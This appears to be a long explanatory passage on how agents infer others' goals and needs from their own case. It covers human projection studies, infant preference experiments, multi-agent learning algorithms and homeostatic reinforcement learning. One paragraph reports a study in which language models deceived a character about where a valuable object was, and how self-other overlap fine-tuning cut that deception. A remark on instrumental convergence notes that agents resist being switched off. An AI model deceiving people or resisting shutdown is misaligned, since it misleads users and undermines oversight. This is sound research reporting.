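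The second experiment gave 97 students the answer of one supposedly random stranger, which should count as much as their own. Their own answer moved their estimates by 21 points, but the stranger's moved them by fewer than 10.

The third study used the sandwich board again. Students imagined learning that 20 randomly chosen participants had all agreed to wear it. After those 20, one more choice should shift an estimate by about 4.5 points, but the estimates of students who would have agreed themselves and those who would have refused still differed by 15 points.

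Students in the same experiment seem to have made a bigger mistake by giving far too little weight to what they had learnt about other people. After 20 agreements out of 20, the formula gives about 95 per cent, but the students who would have agreed estimated 67 per cent and the others 52. This error reduced both groups' accuracy more than the excess weight they gave their own choice. The formula does assume that every share was equally likely beforehand, and a student might reasonably have started with a lower guess. However, students who drew imaginary chips from an urn also adjusted their estimates too little, even though their instructions stated that assumption. Three quarters of them stayed at 50 per cent after drawing one blue chip.

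When people use other evidence badly, their own attitudes may be their best guide to someone else's. Hoch (1987), in *Perceived Consensus and Predictive Accuracy*, had people predict the attitudes of the average married American consumer, their fellow graduate students or their spouse. He found that 65 per cent of them would have been more accurate if they had given their own attitudes more weight, because they had trouble finding other useful information and applying it consistently.

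Among Hoch's participants, 63 per cent of those predicting consumers projected too much, compared with 16 per cent of those predicting fellow students and 24 per cent of those predicting spouses. This pattern would be expected if one's own case is informative only about members of one's own population. An artificial observer can keep an exact count of what it has seen, so it has less reason than Hoch's participants to rely on its own case.

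### Preferences that visibly differ, and needs that don't show

In those experiments, people guessed about strangers. A simpler test is to show someone outright that another person's preference differs from their own. Repacholi and Gopnik (1997), in *Early Reasoning About Desires*, did this with 81 infants aged 14 months and 78 aged 18 months. Each infant tasted crackers and raw broccoli, and 93 per cent preferred the crackers. An experimenter then tasted both. For half of the infants she acted delighted by the crackers and disgusted by the broccoli, and for the other half she did the reverse. She then held out her hand midway between the two bowls and asked for some.

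| | 14 months | 18 months |
|---|---|---|
| Gave her any food | 32% | 70% |
| Gave the right food when she shared the usual liking for crackers | 72% | 76% |
| Gave the right food when she preferred broccoli | 13% | 69% |

The younger infants mostly gave the experimenter crackers, whichever food she had shown she liked. Most of the older ones gave her what she liked, even when they didn't like it themselves. Within the older group, those under about 18 months and a week chose at chance when her taste differed from theirs.

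The contrast is weaker than it looks from the percentages, because many of the younger infants gave nothing. Only eight of them responded when the experimenter preferred broccoli, and the 13 per cent is one of those eight. Repacholi and Gopnik also consider whether some of the infants who gave nothing had noticed the conflict but did not know how to resolve it.

*Learning to reason about desires*, a later training study, cites further research supporting a shift between 14 and 18 months and investigates what kind of evidence causes it. But Hobbs and Spelke (2015) say that the wider evidence conflicts on when children come to understand preferences and desires. The experiment is more useful here as a clear example of the task than as evidence of a firm date in child development.

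A bodily need is harder to judge than a taste, because the other person may give no sign of it. One way to judge it is to imagine being in their situation. *Changing Places* (Van Boven, Loewenstein and colleagues, 2013) describes a 2003 study in which people read about three hikers who had to go several days without food in the Alaskan wilderness. When asked to imagine what the hikers thought and felt, 79 per cent mentioned putting themselves in the hikers' place. In a follow-up with 139 students, men reported doing this for a woman in a dangerous childbirth, and women for a man with testicular cancer, though both did so somewhat less than for a protagonist of their own sex.

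Van Boven and colleagues conclude that people predict someone else's reaction by first predicting their own in the same situation, and then adjusting for how the other person differs from them. Either judgement can be wrong. People tend to underestimate how strongly hunger, fear or pain would affect them, and they make the same error about others even when they judge the similarity correctly. A robot that has never run its battery below 30 per cent might likewise misjudge a machine at 5 per cent, because it has never learnt what it would do at that level itself.

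The observer's present state can also bias the judgement. MindBlog's *We don't project our visceral states* (2012) summarises two experiments. In one, people standing outside in winter overestimated how much the cold bothered others. In the other, people who had eaten salty snacks without water overestimated others' thirst. Ahn, Oettingen and Gollwitzer (2017), in *Projection of visceral needs*, likewise found more projection when they made people thirsty and left the thirst unsatisfied. Gordon's exception for bodily states guards against this error.

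In both experiments that MindBlog summarises, the effect vanished when participants believed the people they were judging held opposing political views. This removed a bias, but for an odd reason, since political views don't affect how cold a person gets. The participants seem to have treated one conspicuous difference as a difference in everything. A robot would make the same mistake if it stopped using its own case to infer the needs of a machine that had the same battery but different paint.

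### When to start from oneself, and when to stop

The observer should start from its own case when it has seen little of the other agent and has reason to think that the two share whatever produces the preference in question. It should count its own case as a single example, even if it knows of many copies of itself. It should assume that the other agent would respond to a situation as it would, but not that the other agent is currently in the same state.

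The observer should then revise this starting point at the rate the formula gives as it observes other agents of the same kind. It should revise it much faster when it sees what the particular agent does when facing the choice. In the example of the experimenter with the broccoli, assume for illustration that a person who prefers crackers would look so pleased with broccoli one time in 20, and a person who prefers broccoli 19 times in 20. An observer that likes crackers and knows nothing else starts with odds of 2 to 1 that she prefers crackers too. After her reaction the odds are 2 × 0.05 to 1 × 0.95, which leaves a 10 per cent chance that she prefers crackers. If the observer had known at the start that 93 per cent of people like her prefer crackers, the chance after the same reaction would still be 41 per cent, and it should look for a second sign before choosing a bowl.

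Trying harder to imagine the other agent's position does not replace such signs. *Perspective Mistaking*, by Eyal, Steffel and Epley, reports 25 experiments on whether telling people to adopt another person's perspective helps them judge that person's mind more accurately. It concludes that accuracy requires getting the person's perspective from them rather than imagining it. If the unfamiliar machine broadcasts its charge level, the observer should read the broadcast before trying to imagine the machine's position.

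### Reading human motives into machines

*Empathic Inference*, an entry on the forum LessWrong by the pseudonymous joaolkf, argues that people cannot predict an AI system by asking what they would do in its place, because an AI will not have human-like motives unless somebody explicitly programs them in. It says this habit leads some people to the common error of assuming that a superintelligent AI would have to be benevolent, or would have to be malignant.

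The warning is sound, but the exception is too narrow. Developers train language models on human writing, and such a model can learn human patterns of choice that nobody programmed. People may therefore be able to predict something about how the model will respond to an insult or a request for help from how they would respond themselves. Their own case is a much weaker guide to its needs. When a model writes that it is hungry, it most likely does so because people write such things, since it has no body that needs food.

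*Anthropomorphisation vs value learning*, a post from the same forum, argues that humans can read one another's motives because they share an evolved "empathy module", which also makes them see motives in the weather and the stock market. Weakening the module would reduce these false attributions, but people would then misread one another more often. The post infers that humans and an alien species would misjudge each other's motives however much information they had about each other.

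A commenter on the post disputes that anyone needs such a module. A new factory worker can learn what it means for a machine to be "flooping" by watching a colleague point it out a few times, even though nobody can define the word. Aliens could learn "wants to take a walk" from labelled examples in the same way. The post's author replies that objects such as doorknobs exist in the world, whereas a goal is an interpretation someone puts on an agent. Another commenter points out that people have long traded with distant civilisations and learn to read animals as they get used to them.

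The commenters have the stronger argument about the warehouse robot. It can learn from records of machines whose errands are known that a raised fork usually precedes a pick-up, even if it has no fork itself. The author's point still applies when no one can label the records with the machines' errands, or when two labels fit the records equally well.

### What very different agents may still have in common

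An observer that stops projecting its own preferences onto another agent can still make some assumptions about what that agent needs. Most goals require energy, working parts and time, and an agent will usually fail to achieve its goals if someone switches it off. Agents with very different goals may therefore seek some of the same means. Writers on AI safety call this instrumental convergence, and it doesn't require the agents to resemble each other or the observer.

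In an invented example, a machine has enough charge left to travel 200 metres. It is heading for one of ten equally likely delivery points, only one of which is within range. The observer doesn't know which point is the goal, but can be 90 per cent confident that the machine needs to charge before reaching it.

That figure depends on the list of ten. If nine of the delivery points had been nearby, the same reasoning would have given 10 per cent. The claim that *most* goals need resources likewise assumes some way of counting goals, and no way of counting is obviously right. For every reward function that favours a long journey, someone can write another that favours standing still. Real machines also get their goals from designers, owners or training, rather than at random from a list, and a system trained only on short tasks may have no goal that lasts beyond the current task.

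The conclusion is also weaker than it may sound. A machine that needs 40 per cent charge for its errand has a reason to charge to that level, but it won't necessarily occupy the dock until it is full or keep other machines away. It may get its power from an overhead rail and not need the dock. A shared need produces shared behaviour only in agents that plan ahead, so the carrier that follows a painted line will pass the dock without stopping, however low its battery is.

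The observer can check most of these conditions by looking at the machine. If it runs on a battery, has a long way to go and has turned aside to recharge before, it will probably do so again. That prediction is good because so many goals require a stop at the dock, but for the same reason the observer learns little from the stop about which goal the machine has. If the machine charges only when its errand requires it, seeing it dock rules out the one nearby delivery point and leaves the other nine equally likely.

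## Explaining another's actions with one's own policy

To work out which of the nine remaining delivery points the machine is heading for, the observer has to watch how it travels and ask which destination would explain that movement. The observer already has one rule that links destinations to movements, which is its own policy. If the observer would turn left here on the way to point 4 and go straight on for every other point, a left turn suggests that the machine is going to point 4.

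Raileanu, Denton and colleagues (2018), in *Modeling Others using Oneself in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, turned this idea into an algorithm called Self Other-Modeling. They tested it in two-player games. Each player sees the whole board but can't see the other's goal or ask about it. Its reward depends on both goals, so it does better if it can work out the other player's goal.

### One network for both players

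Each player has a neural network with three inputs: the state from its own position, its own goal z_self, and its estimate of the other player's goal, ẑ_other. The main output is a policy. The player uses the network in two ways:

- To choose its own action: π_self = f(s_self, z_self, ẑ_other; θ)
- To explain the other's action: π_other = f(s_other, ẑ_other, z_self; θ)

The player uses the same network weights, θ, to choose its own action and to explain the other's. To explain the other's action, it swaps the two goals and marks the other's location as its own. The output is then what the player would do from that location if it had the goal ẑ_other.

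A game runs as follows:

1. The player starts by giving every possible goal of the other player equal weight.
2. When it is the player's turn, it takes the goal with the largest weight, feeds it to the network as if it were certain, and draws an action from the resulting policy.
3. When the other player takes an action a, the player computes π_other and the loss −log π_other(a), which is small if the network made that action probable.
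4. The player keeps θ fixed and changes its goal estimate slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. In most of the experiments it did this ten times per step.
5. After the game, ordinary reinforcement learning updates θ from the player's own rewards.

The fourth step requires a value that can change by small amounts, but the goals are separate items on a list. The algorithm therefore uses a randomised blend of goals, called a Gumbel-Softmax sample.

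Suppose, for example, that the possible goals are red, blue and green, and the player's network gives the observed action a probability of 0.7 under red, 0.2 under blue and 0.1 under green. For simplicity, we ignore the randomness and assume that a blend of goals produces the same blend of policies. Ten adjustments of the estimate with a step size of 0.1, the step size Raileanu and colleagues used, then raise the estimated weight of red from 33 to 46 per cent and lower blue and green to 28 and 26 per cent.

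With equal priors, Bayes' rule would give 70, 20 and 10 per cent. Further adjustments for the same action would push red past 70 per cent and towards 100, because the algorithm favours the goal that makes the action most probable. The weights therefore rank the goals but don't measure how sure the observer should be. The size of the leading goal's weight doesn't affect the player's choice of action, because that goal enters the network in the same form whether it has 46 or 99 per cent of the weight.

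The algorithm also treats the other player as having information it lacks. When the player computes π_other, it uses its own real goal where the other player would have only an estimate of that goal. This is like predicting that the treasure's owner will look in the new hiding place. The error should do the most harm early in a game, before the other player has had much chance to guess the goal.

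### Coins, recipes and doors

Raileanu and colleagues compared Self Other-Modeling with four other systems and trained each with five random seeds. One received the other player's true goal, which gave an upper bound on performance. Another had no model of the other player. The remaining two learnt to predict the other player's next action without estimating a goal, one inside the policy network and the other with a separate network.

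In the coin game, two players collect coins in three colours, and each has a colour as its goal. If the goals are red and blue, both players receive

R = red² + blue² − green²

where each term counts the coins that either of them has picked up. Four red and four blue coins are worth 32 points, while four red, two blue and two green are worth only 16. A player that knows only its own colour can't tell which of the other two will cost it points.

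Self Other-Modeling earned more than every system except the one that received the true goal. It collected clearly more coins of its partner's colour than of the unwanted colour. The two action predictors learnt something about how their partner moved, and correctly predicted about half of its moves. But they did not learn to use its goal, and collected as many unwanted coins as coins in their partner's colour.

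In the recipe game, two players compete to gather three items each, such as two suns and a star. Their recipes overlap, so there aren't enough items for both. Self Other-Modeling won about 75 to 80 per cent of its games against the systems that weren't given the opponent's true goal, and they won about 15 to 20 per cent. It lost by a large margin to the system that was given the true goal, so its mistakes about the opponent's goal still hurt its results.

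In the door game, two players must cooperate in unequal roles. Five goals lie behind five doors on the left of the board, and each door stays open only while someone stands on its switch on the right. One player has to ignore its own goal, infer the other's, and stand on the matching switch, while the other only has to walk to its goal. Raileanu and colleagues drew the players at random from a pool of five and hid their identities, so that no agent could recognise a partner who always took the same role.

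This game was harder for Self Other-Modeling, because an agent can't use its own policy to explain a partner's walk to a switch until it has learnt to operate switches itself. Each agent had to master both roles before its policy was useful as a model of the other player. The algorithm still won more often on average than the action predictors, but by a smaller margin. It also took longer to find the right goal, so it had less of the game left in which to use it.

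Across the three games, Self Other-Modeling identified the other player's goal in about 60 to 80 per cent of episodes. Raileanu and colleagues counted an estimate as correct only if it stayed correct until the end of the game. In the coin and recipe games, 80 per cent of the correct identifications came within the first five steps. Adjusting the estimate five times per step instead of once improved performance in the coin game by 6.9 per cent, but going from 10 to 20 adjustments added less than 0.45 per cent.

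These games suited the method well because both players could take the same actions, chose from the same list of goals and had practised the same game. Raileanu and colleagues left it to later work to model agents with different abilities, rewards or strategies, and a warehouse robot is likely to meet such agents.

### When the other agent would choose differently

In an invented example, the only way to the charging dock is up a ramp. A machine can reach the loading bay by the same ramp or by a longer flat route. The observer's small wheels slip on slopes, so it takes the ramp with probability only 0.05 when heading for the bay, but 0.95 when heading for the dock.

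A machine with large wheels drives up the ramp on its way to the bay. If the observer initially thinks both destinations are equally likely and reasons from its own policy, it becomes 95 per cent confident that the machine is going to the dock. Its confidence should stay at 50 per cent, because this machine would take the ramp to either place. If the observer sees the machine make the same trip again and assumes the destination hasn't changed, its confidence rises to 99.7 per cent.

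More effort at inference wouldn't fix this, because the observer is interpreting the movement with the wrong policy. If it noticed that the other agent had larger wheels, it could edit a copy of its planner to allow for them, but differences in software or training are harder to notice.

### Learning from one's own actions to read others'

Self Other-Modeling searches for the other agent's goal again at every step. An observer could instead train a second network to infer goals directly from actions. The observer has plenty of training examples, because it can pair each of its own past actions with the goal it had at the time.

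Wang, Shelim and colleagues (2026), in *MetaMind*, built a system that works this way. An agent first learns a forward model, which predicts what will follow from its actions given its goal and its belief. "Belief" here means a list of numbers that encodes the agent's observation and goal, rather than a statement such as "the dock is free". The agent then learns two inverse functions from its own record of actions:

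- ĝ_t = Ψ(earlier actions, ĝ_{t−1}), which estimates its goal
- b̂_t = Ω(a_t, ĝ_t), which estimates its belief when it took action a_t

Because the agent knows its own goal g and belief b, it can train both inverse functions to reduce the squared errors ‖ĝ − g‖² and ‖b̂ − b‖². It also checks the estimates by feeding them into its own policy and comparing the resulting action with the one it took. Wang and colleagues call this self-reflection. The agent then applies the same functions to the actions of other agents, whose goals and beliefs it doesn't know.

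Wang and colleagues introduce the self-reflection step because several goals and beliefs can explain the same behaviour. The step rejects explanations that would have led to different actions, but not wrong ones that would have led to the same actions. Suppose the observer drives along the corridor to the loading bay and its inverse function returns "dock". Its policy for reaching the dock produces the same moves, so the wrong answer passes.

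The inverse functions also receive only the other agent's actions, not its position or surroundings. Moving a metre east may take one machine towards the dock and another away from it, and the functions can tell the two cases apart only from the machines' earlier actions.

### What the StarCraft results say about goals

Wang and colleagues tested MetaMind on 13 maps from the StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge, in which teams of units fight and each unit sees only part of the battlefield. MetaMind won more often on all 13 maps than DCWMC, whose agents exchange messages. Compared with MARIE, which pools information from all agents during training, it won more often on nine maps and less often on four.

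On a map where three units face five, MetaMind won 80.4 per cent of games, MARIE 72.4 and DCWMC 46.1. Some of MetaMind's other leads over MARIE are too small to mean much. On one map, MetaMind won 92.7 per cent and MARIE 91.8, with standard deviations of 5.1 and 6.8.

Wang and colleagues also tested whether the agents could work with unfamiliar partners, by replacing one member of a trained team with an agent from a separate training run. Averaged over eight maps, the median win rate was 62.7 per cent for MetaMind and 25.9 per cent for MARIE. MetaMind used few-shot tuning, adjusting its inverse belief function on short, unlabelled records of the new partner's actions, so the result doesn't show how well the function would have worked without tuning. The new partners had also learnt by the same method, so they differed less from the team than a machine from another manufacturer would.

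Win rates are only indirect evidence that an agent has identified anyone's goal. MetaMind also has a planner and a component that combines its estimates of all the other agents, and either could account for some of the wins. The paper's appendix describes the goals on 12 maps, nine of which have only one category of goal. On those nine maps, an agent does not need to work out which category its teammates' goals belong to, although it may still gain from estimating their beliefs.

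### How alike the two agents have to be

The paper's theorems are more directly about identifying goals. For each candidate goal g, the observer uses its own models to predict the other agent's next action, ã_{t+1}(g), and subtracts the prediction from the action it then sees. Actions are lists of numbers, so the difference has a size. Over H steps, the total error is

d(g) = √( Σ ‖a_{t+1} − ã_{t+1}(g)‖² ), where the sum runs over the H − 1 predictions

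The observer picks the goal with the smallest error. Even the true goal will leave some error if the two agents differ, and Wang and colleagues bound that error using a quantity δ, called the mismatch. The mismatch combines differences between the agents' policies, differences between their models of how beliefs change, and errors in the belief the observer attributes to the other agent.

The condition also involves a gap, γ. To find it, compare the full list of prediction errors under the true goal with the list under each wrong goal, and take the smallest distance. Theorem 1 states that the observer will pick the true goal if

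δ < γ / 2

The reason is simple. The true goal's error is at most δ, and by the triangle inequality every wrong goal's error is at least γ − δ. If δ is less than half of γ, the true goal must have the smaller error. With a gap of 1 and a mismatch of 0.4, the true goal has an error of at most 0.4 and every other goal at least 0.6. With a mismatch of 0.6, the true goal might have an error of 0.6 and a wrong one 0.4. (The printed proof adds γ to the true goal's error at a point where the argument only supports subtracting that error from γ, but the theorem still holds.)

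This condition concerns how similarly the agents choose their actions. Two robots with different networks can meet it if they would act alike, while a worn wheel that changes one robot's routes can make it fail even when their networks are identical. Whether the condition holds also depends on the surroundings. In the corridor, the observer makes the same predictions for the dock and the bay, so the gap is zero and even a perfect copy of the machine's policy wouldn't satisfy the condition. On the ramp, the predictions for the two destinations are far apart, but the mismatch is so large that those for the wrong destination have the smaller error.

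An observer can't calculate δ without knowing the other agent's goal and models. But if the true goal is on the observer's list of candidates, δ is at least as large as the smallest prediction error it finds for any candidate. An observer that predicts badly under every candidate goal therefore knows that the other agent chooses differently than the observer does or has a goal that isn't on the list.

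Theorem 2 gives a number of steps that is enough to identify the goal:

H ≥ 1 + m(⌊L⌋ + 1), where L = (4δ / (ρ√β))²

The brackets around L mean rounding down. The gap in this formula, ρ, is the smallest distance between the codes for any two goals. It differs from γ, which measures distances between prediction errors. The number β is a lower bound on how strongly those errors respond to a change of goal over any m consecutive steps.

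With the invented values ρ = 1, β = 1 and m = 2, a mismatch of 0.3 gives L = 1.44, so five steps are enough. A mismatch of 0.6 gives L = 5.76, and the observer needs 13 steps.

It is tempting to read this as saying that an observer can make up for any difference by watching longer. But δ is itself a sum over the steps:

δ = √(α₀² + α₁² + … + α_{H−2}²), where α_t is the mismatch at step t

If the mismatch is the same at every step, δ grows with the square root of H − 1. The following figures use the same values of ρ, β and m, with a mismatch of 0.2 per step:

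| Steps watched | Total mismatch δ | Steps the theorem then requires |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.40 | 7 |
| 7 | 0.49 | 9 |
| 9 | 0.57 | 13 |
| 13 | 0.69 | 17 |

The observer never meets the requirement, however long it watches. With these values, that happens whenever the mismatch per step is above about 0.177. At 0.15 per step, three steps are enough to meet it. So a small, steady difference between the agents can be harmless, but a slightly larger one removes the guarantee.

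The theorem gives conditions under which the observer must be right, including that the goal codes lie close together and that behaviour distinguishes the goals in every stretch of m steps. If a condition fails, the observer loses this guarantee but may still be right.

Wang and colleagues acknowledge that MetaMind assumes a shared task structure, and that identification may fail when agents compete or have goals outside the known set. MetaMind also depends on a clear view of the other agents. All of the tests were in simulation.

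### Using a model of oneself for other purposes

An observer that only has to avoid a collision may not need to infer the other agent's goal. Winfield (2018), in *Experiments in Artificial Theory of Mind*, proposed giving robots an internal simulator and presented it as a computational version of simulation theory. According to *Experiments in artificial culture*, the simulator contains an exact copy of the robot's controller, along with models of the robot, its surroundings and the other agents in them. The robot typically simulates 30 possible actions every half second, looking ten seconds ahead for each.

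In one experiment, a robot used this method to cross a corridor safely by predicting how nearby robots would move. Scientific American's *How to Make a Robot Use Theory of Mind* reports that the crossing took 50 per cent longer than when the robot drove straight across without predicting their movements.

A simulator of this kind predicts the consequences of possible actions. A robot could predict how a neighbour would avoid a wall by running its own controller from the neighbour's position, as long as the neighbour avoids walls in a similar way. To infer where the neighbour is going, the robot would also have to simulate several possible goals and compare the resulting movements with the neighbour's actual ones, as Self Other-Modeling does.

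Carauleanu, Vaiana and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Safe and Honest AI Agents with Neural Self-Other Overlap*, used self-other overlap fine-tuning to make language models less deceptive. They gave the models pairs of prompts that differed only in whether "you" or "Bob" planned to steal an object, and trained them to reduce the difference between their internal activations for the two. In a story where Bob asks a model which room holds a valuable object they both want, the share of answers that misled him fell from 73.6 to 17.3 per cent in the smallest model, and from 100 per cent to 9.4 and 2.7 per cent in two larger ones. This doesn't test goal inference, because the story states what Bob wants. If a model's representations of itself and Bob became identical, it could no longer attribute a goal to him that it didn't have itself. The models still answered correctly at least 95 per cent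 of the time when asked where Bob thought an object was, but that question tests whether they can track his beliefs rather than his goals.

### Comparing with stored cases instead

An observer that doesn't resemble the machine it is watching can compare the machine's behaviour with past cases in which the observer knew the goal, instead of using its own policy. If it remembers a forklift picking up a pallet and now sees an unfamiliar machine raise a fork at a shelf, it can match the machine to the forklift and the shelf to the pallet, and infer that the machine is trying to pick up the shelf.

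Rabkina and Forbus, in *Analogical Reasoning for Intent Recognition and Action Prediction in Multi-Agent Systems*, tested a system called Analogical Theory of Mind, which compares new cases with stored ones. It stores each case as a set of statements, such as "agent A moves towards the stag", with links showing what causes what. Given a new case, it quickly compares content to find up to three similar cases, then uses a slower comparison to pick the one with the most similar structure. It fills gaps in the new case with the corresponding facts from that match.

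The test used nine short scenes from a game called stag-hunt, in which a hunter can catch a hare alone but needs at least one other hunter to catch a stag. For each scene, the system learnt from the other eight and then judged which pairs of hunters were cooperating. It was right 77 per cent of the time after one step, 81 per cent after two and 96 per cent after three. Only nine of the 27 pairs cooperated, so always answering "no" would have been right 67 per cent of the time, only ten points below the one-step result. The system also predicted how the hunters and stags would move with 63 per cent accuracy, compared with 33 per cent for guessing.

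Rabkina and Forbus counted two hunters as intending to cooperate if they caught a stag together. They point out that this can be wrong, because hunters who cooperate may fail to catch a stag, and two hunters chasing the same hare may happen to corner one. They reported that their model was more accurate than a Bayesian model on the same scenes, but Rabkina, Kantharaju and colleagues (2020), in *Recognizing the Goals of Uninspectable Agents*, found no statistically significant difference between the two models, or between either model and people.

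In a harder test in the 2020 paper, an agent in the game Minecraft tried to obtain one of seven foods, such as cake or potatoes, and the system had to recognise which. Rabkina and colleagues compared the system with PANDA-REC, a program that uses a hand-written model of the task to look for a goal whose plan would begin with the observed actions.

| What the observer received | PANDA-REC | Stored cases |
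|---|---|---|
| The agent's own plan | 100% | 92% |
| The actions it carried out, with their targets | 63% | 90% |
| Visible movements only, using models built for actions with targets | 30% | 90% |
| Visible movements only, using models built for visible movements | 63% | 88% |

PANDA-REC did best when it received the agent's plan and a matching model of the task. It did worst when its model required a step such as "move to the chicken" and the record showed only a movement to some location. Matching against stored cases worked better with such records because a partial match was enough. If an agent throws something at the ground and later harvests something, the system can recognise planting without knowing the crop, though it may mistake potatoes for carrots.

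The system is robust, but it had to learn from about 90 recorded episodes at a time, each labelled with the agent's goal, whereas PANDA-REC needed no examples. It was also given whole episodes, and Rabkina and colleagues leave open how well it would do partway through one. A robot meant to help would need to recognise another agent's goal before the agent achieves it.

The warehouse robot could easily get labelled episodes by recording its own errands, since it knows the goal of each one. But the record would contain only routes it chose itself. In the ramp example, every stored trip to the bay would probably follow the flat route, so a large-wheeled machine driving up the slope would match the stored trips to the dock. The robot would make the same mistake as before unless someone added trips by machines with other wheels.

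## Reading another's needs from one's own

A robot's record of its own errands can help it work out where another machine is going, but not whether that machine needs anything. A goal shapes what an agent does, so an observer that watches for long enough will usually see some sign of it. But an agent can have a need without doing anything that reveals it. Examples include a carrier that follows a painted line, and a machine with a low battery that can't drive to the charging dock because a fallen pallet is in the way.

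To notice such needs before the machine stops working, the observer has to rely on signs such as a warning light or the pitch of a motor, rather than on purposeful actions. It also has to know which internal state each sign indicates. It can learn this from itself, because it can measure its own charge and see its own warning light, and then apply what it has learnt to machines built the same way.

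### Reward as a reduction in drive

In ordinary reinforcement learning, a designer decides which outcomes earn a reward. Keramati and Gutkin (2014), in *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*, derive the rewards from the state of the agent's body instead. Homeostasis is the process by which living things keep variables such as temperature and blood sugar within narrow limits. In this theory, an agent's drive is the distance between its internal state and its set points:

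D(H) = (Σ |h*_i − h_i|ⁿ)^(1/m), where the sum runs over the internal variables

H is the list of present levels, and the constants n and m determine how steeply the drive grows. The reward for an outcome is the amount by which it reduces the drive:

r = D(H_t) − D(H_{t+1})

Suppose a machine has only one internal variable, its charge, with a set point of 80 per cent. If n = 4 and m = 2, its drive is the squared distance between its charge and the set point.

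| Charge before and after | Drive before | Drive after | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% to 50% | 0.36 | 0.09 | 0.27 |
| 50% to 80% | 0.09 | 0 | 0.09 |
| 80% to 100% | 0 | 0.04 | −0.04 |

The first 30 points of charge earn three times as much reward as the next 30, and charging beyond the set point earns a negative reward. Yoshida, Sprekeler and Gutkin (2025), in *Linking Homeostasis to Reinforcement Learning*, point out that food also has a negative reward once an animal has eaten enough.

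A second need can reduce the reward for charging. Suppose the machine's motor is also too hot, by 0.6 on the same scale. Charging from 20 to 50 per cent then reduces the total drive from 0.51 to 0.37, so the reward is 0.14, about half of what it was without the excess heat. Keramati and Gutkin choose n > m > 1 partly to get this effect, and Yoshida and colleagues cite behavioural evidence that needs compete in this way. An observer might therefore see a machine with a nearly flat battery show little interest in the dock.

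Keramati and Gutkin prove that an agent that maximises its discounted rewards, in which later rewards count for less, also minimises its discounted deviations from the set point. Without discounting, the reward for returning to the set point would cancel the penalty for leaving it. A machine that nearly ran flat and then recharged to 80 per cent would score the same as one that stayed at 80 per cent throughout.

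### Learning to read a partner's expressions

In *Homeostatic Coupling for Prosocial Behavior*, Yoshida and Man (2025) used this kind of reward to study when one simulated agent helps another. They based their simplest task on experiments in which capuchin monkeys shared food through a mesh. One agent, the possessor, has food. The other, the partner, can't reach the food or take any action.

Each agent's energy is either high or low. High energy turns low with probability 0.1 at each step, and low energy stays low until the agent gets food. At every step, the agent with the food either eats, which sets its own energy to high, or passes the food, which sets its partner's energy to high. The episode ends if either agent's energy stays low for ten steps in a row.

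Yoshida and Man compared four conditions:

- **No empathy:** The possessor observes only its own energy and acts to reduce only its own drive.
- **Cognitive empathy:** The possessor also observes the partner's energy, but its reward still depends only on its own drive.
- **Affective empathy:** The possessor doesn't observe the partner's energy, but half of the partner's drive counts as its own: D = D_possessor + 0.5 · D_partner.
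- **Full empathy:** The possessor observes the partner's energy and also has the coupled drive.

"Empathy" here refers only to what the possessor observes and what its reward depends on, and implies nothing about feelings.

The drive in this task is 0.05 at high energy and 3.00 at low energy. A possessor with high energy that passes its food instead of eating it has a one in ten chance of dropping to low energy, which raises its expected drive by about 0.29. It gets nothing in return unless there is coupling, in which case feeding a partner with low energy reduces the possessor's own drive by half of the 2.95 difference, or about 1.47, so passing the food is worth the risk.

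After training, possessors without coupling rarely kept the partner fed, whether or not they could observe its energy. Possessors with coupling kept both agents going for much longer. Those with coupling alone passed food very often because they couldn't see when the partner needed it. Those that could also observe the partner's energy passed food more selectively. Results were similar in a second task, set on a line of five positions. In a third, both agents moved around a field, and coupled agents learnt to bring food to a partner too weak to move.

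Yoshida and Man had already reported these results in *Empathic Coupling of Homeostatic States for Intrinsic Prosociality* (2024), but in that paper the simulator supplied the partner's true energy level. In 2025 they added experiments in which the possessor had to infer it. Each agent displays an expression, which is a list of five numbers that the other agent can see. A small neural network with random, fixed weights calculates the expression from the agent's energy, and both agents have an identical copy of this network. The possessor reads the partner as follows:

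1. It records its own energy, s, together with the expression, v, that it displays at that moment.
2. It trains a second network, the decoder, to recover the energy from the expression, by reducing the average of (dec(v) − s)².
3. It applies the decoder to the partner's expression, which gives an estimate of the partner's energy.
4. It uses the estimate as an observation, or calculates the partner's drive from it and adds half of that to its own drive, or does both.

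MetaMind's agents also learn from their own records before interpreting others, but they need to see the other agent act, while the decoder works even on a partner that does nothing.

Yoshida and Man tested the decoder in the food-sharing task and on the line of five positions, which they call the grid. The partner is stuck at the left end of the grid, and the food is at the right end. The possessor has to fetch the food and can then eat it or carry it to the partner. Energy is a continuous number with a set point of 0. It falls by 0.003 per step and rises by 0.1 with each meal, and the episode ends if either agent's energy leaves the range from −1 to 1. A partner that started at 0 and never ate would last about 333 steps.

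The following figures give the average length of an episode in the grid, in steps, over 20 runs, with 95 per cent confidence intervals.

| What the possessor had | Trained decoder | Untrained decoder |
|---|---|---|
| The partner's expression, no coupling | 356 ± 29 | 368 ± 31 |
| The partner's decoded energy, no coupling | 342 ± 36 | 295 ± 26 |
| Coupling only | 2,147 ± 558 | 1,628 ± 795 |
| Coupling and the partner's expression | 2,625 ± 499 | 1,125 ± 802 |
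| Coupling and the partner's decoded energy | 2,812 ± 368 | 1,182 ± 791 |

Without coupling, episodes lasted about as long as a partner would survive with no food. With coupling and a trained decoder, they lasted at least six times as long. The average was highest when the possessor also observed the decoded energy, but its interval overlaps with the one for coupling alone, so the experiment doesn't establish that observing the partner's energy helped. Training the decoder clearly helped possessors that had coupling and also observed the partner. The evidence is weaker for those with coupling alone, because the intervals for trained and untrained decoders overlap.

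All of these results depend on the two agents having the same expression network. *Artificial Empathy* (Kuhn, Pang and Chauhan, 2026) uses one agent's trained networks as the starting point for modelling another, and it also does not test how well its method works as the agents become less alike.

### Why an untrained decoder still helped

In the grid, episodes with coupling and an untrained decoder lasted at least three times as long as those without coupling, even though the decoder's random weights should make its estimates useless. Yoshida and Man didn't expect this effect and didn't see it in the food-sharing task. They suggest that the continuous energy scale might be responsible, but leave the question open.

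One possible explanation, which they didn't test, is that the set point of 0 is special in networks of this kind. The networks contain units that leave positive inputs unchanged and replace negative ones with 0. If the networks add no constants, an input of 0 gives an output of 0, and doubling the input doubles the output. An untrained decoder might then output 0.2 for an energy of −0.4 and 0.4 for an energy of −0.8. The estimated drives would be 0.04 and 0.16, a quarter of the true ones, but they would still fall whenever a hungry partner ate.

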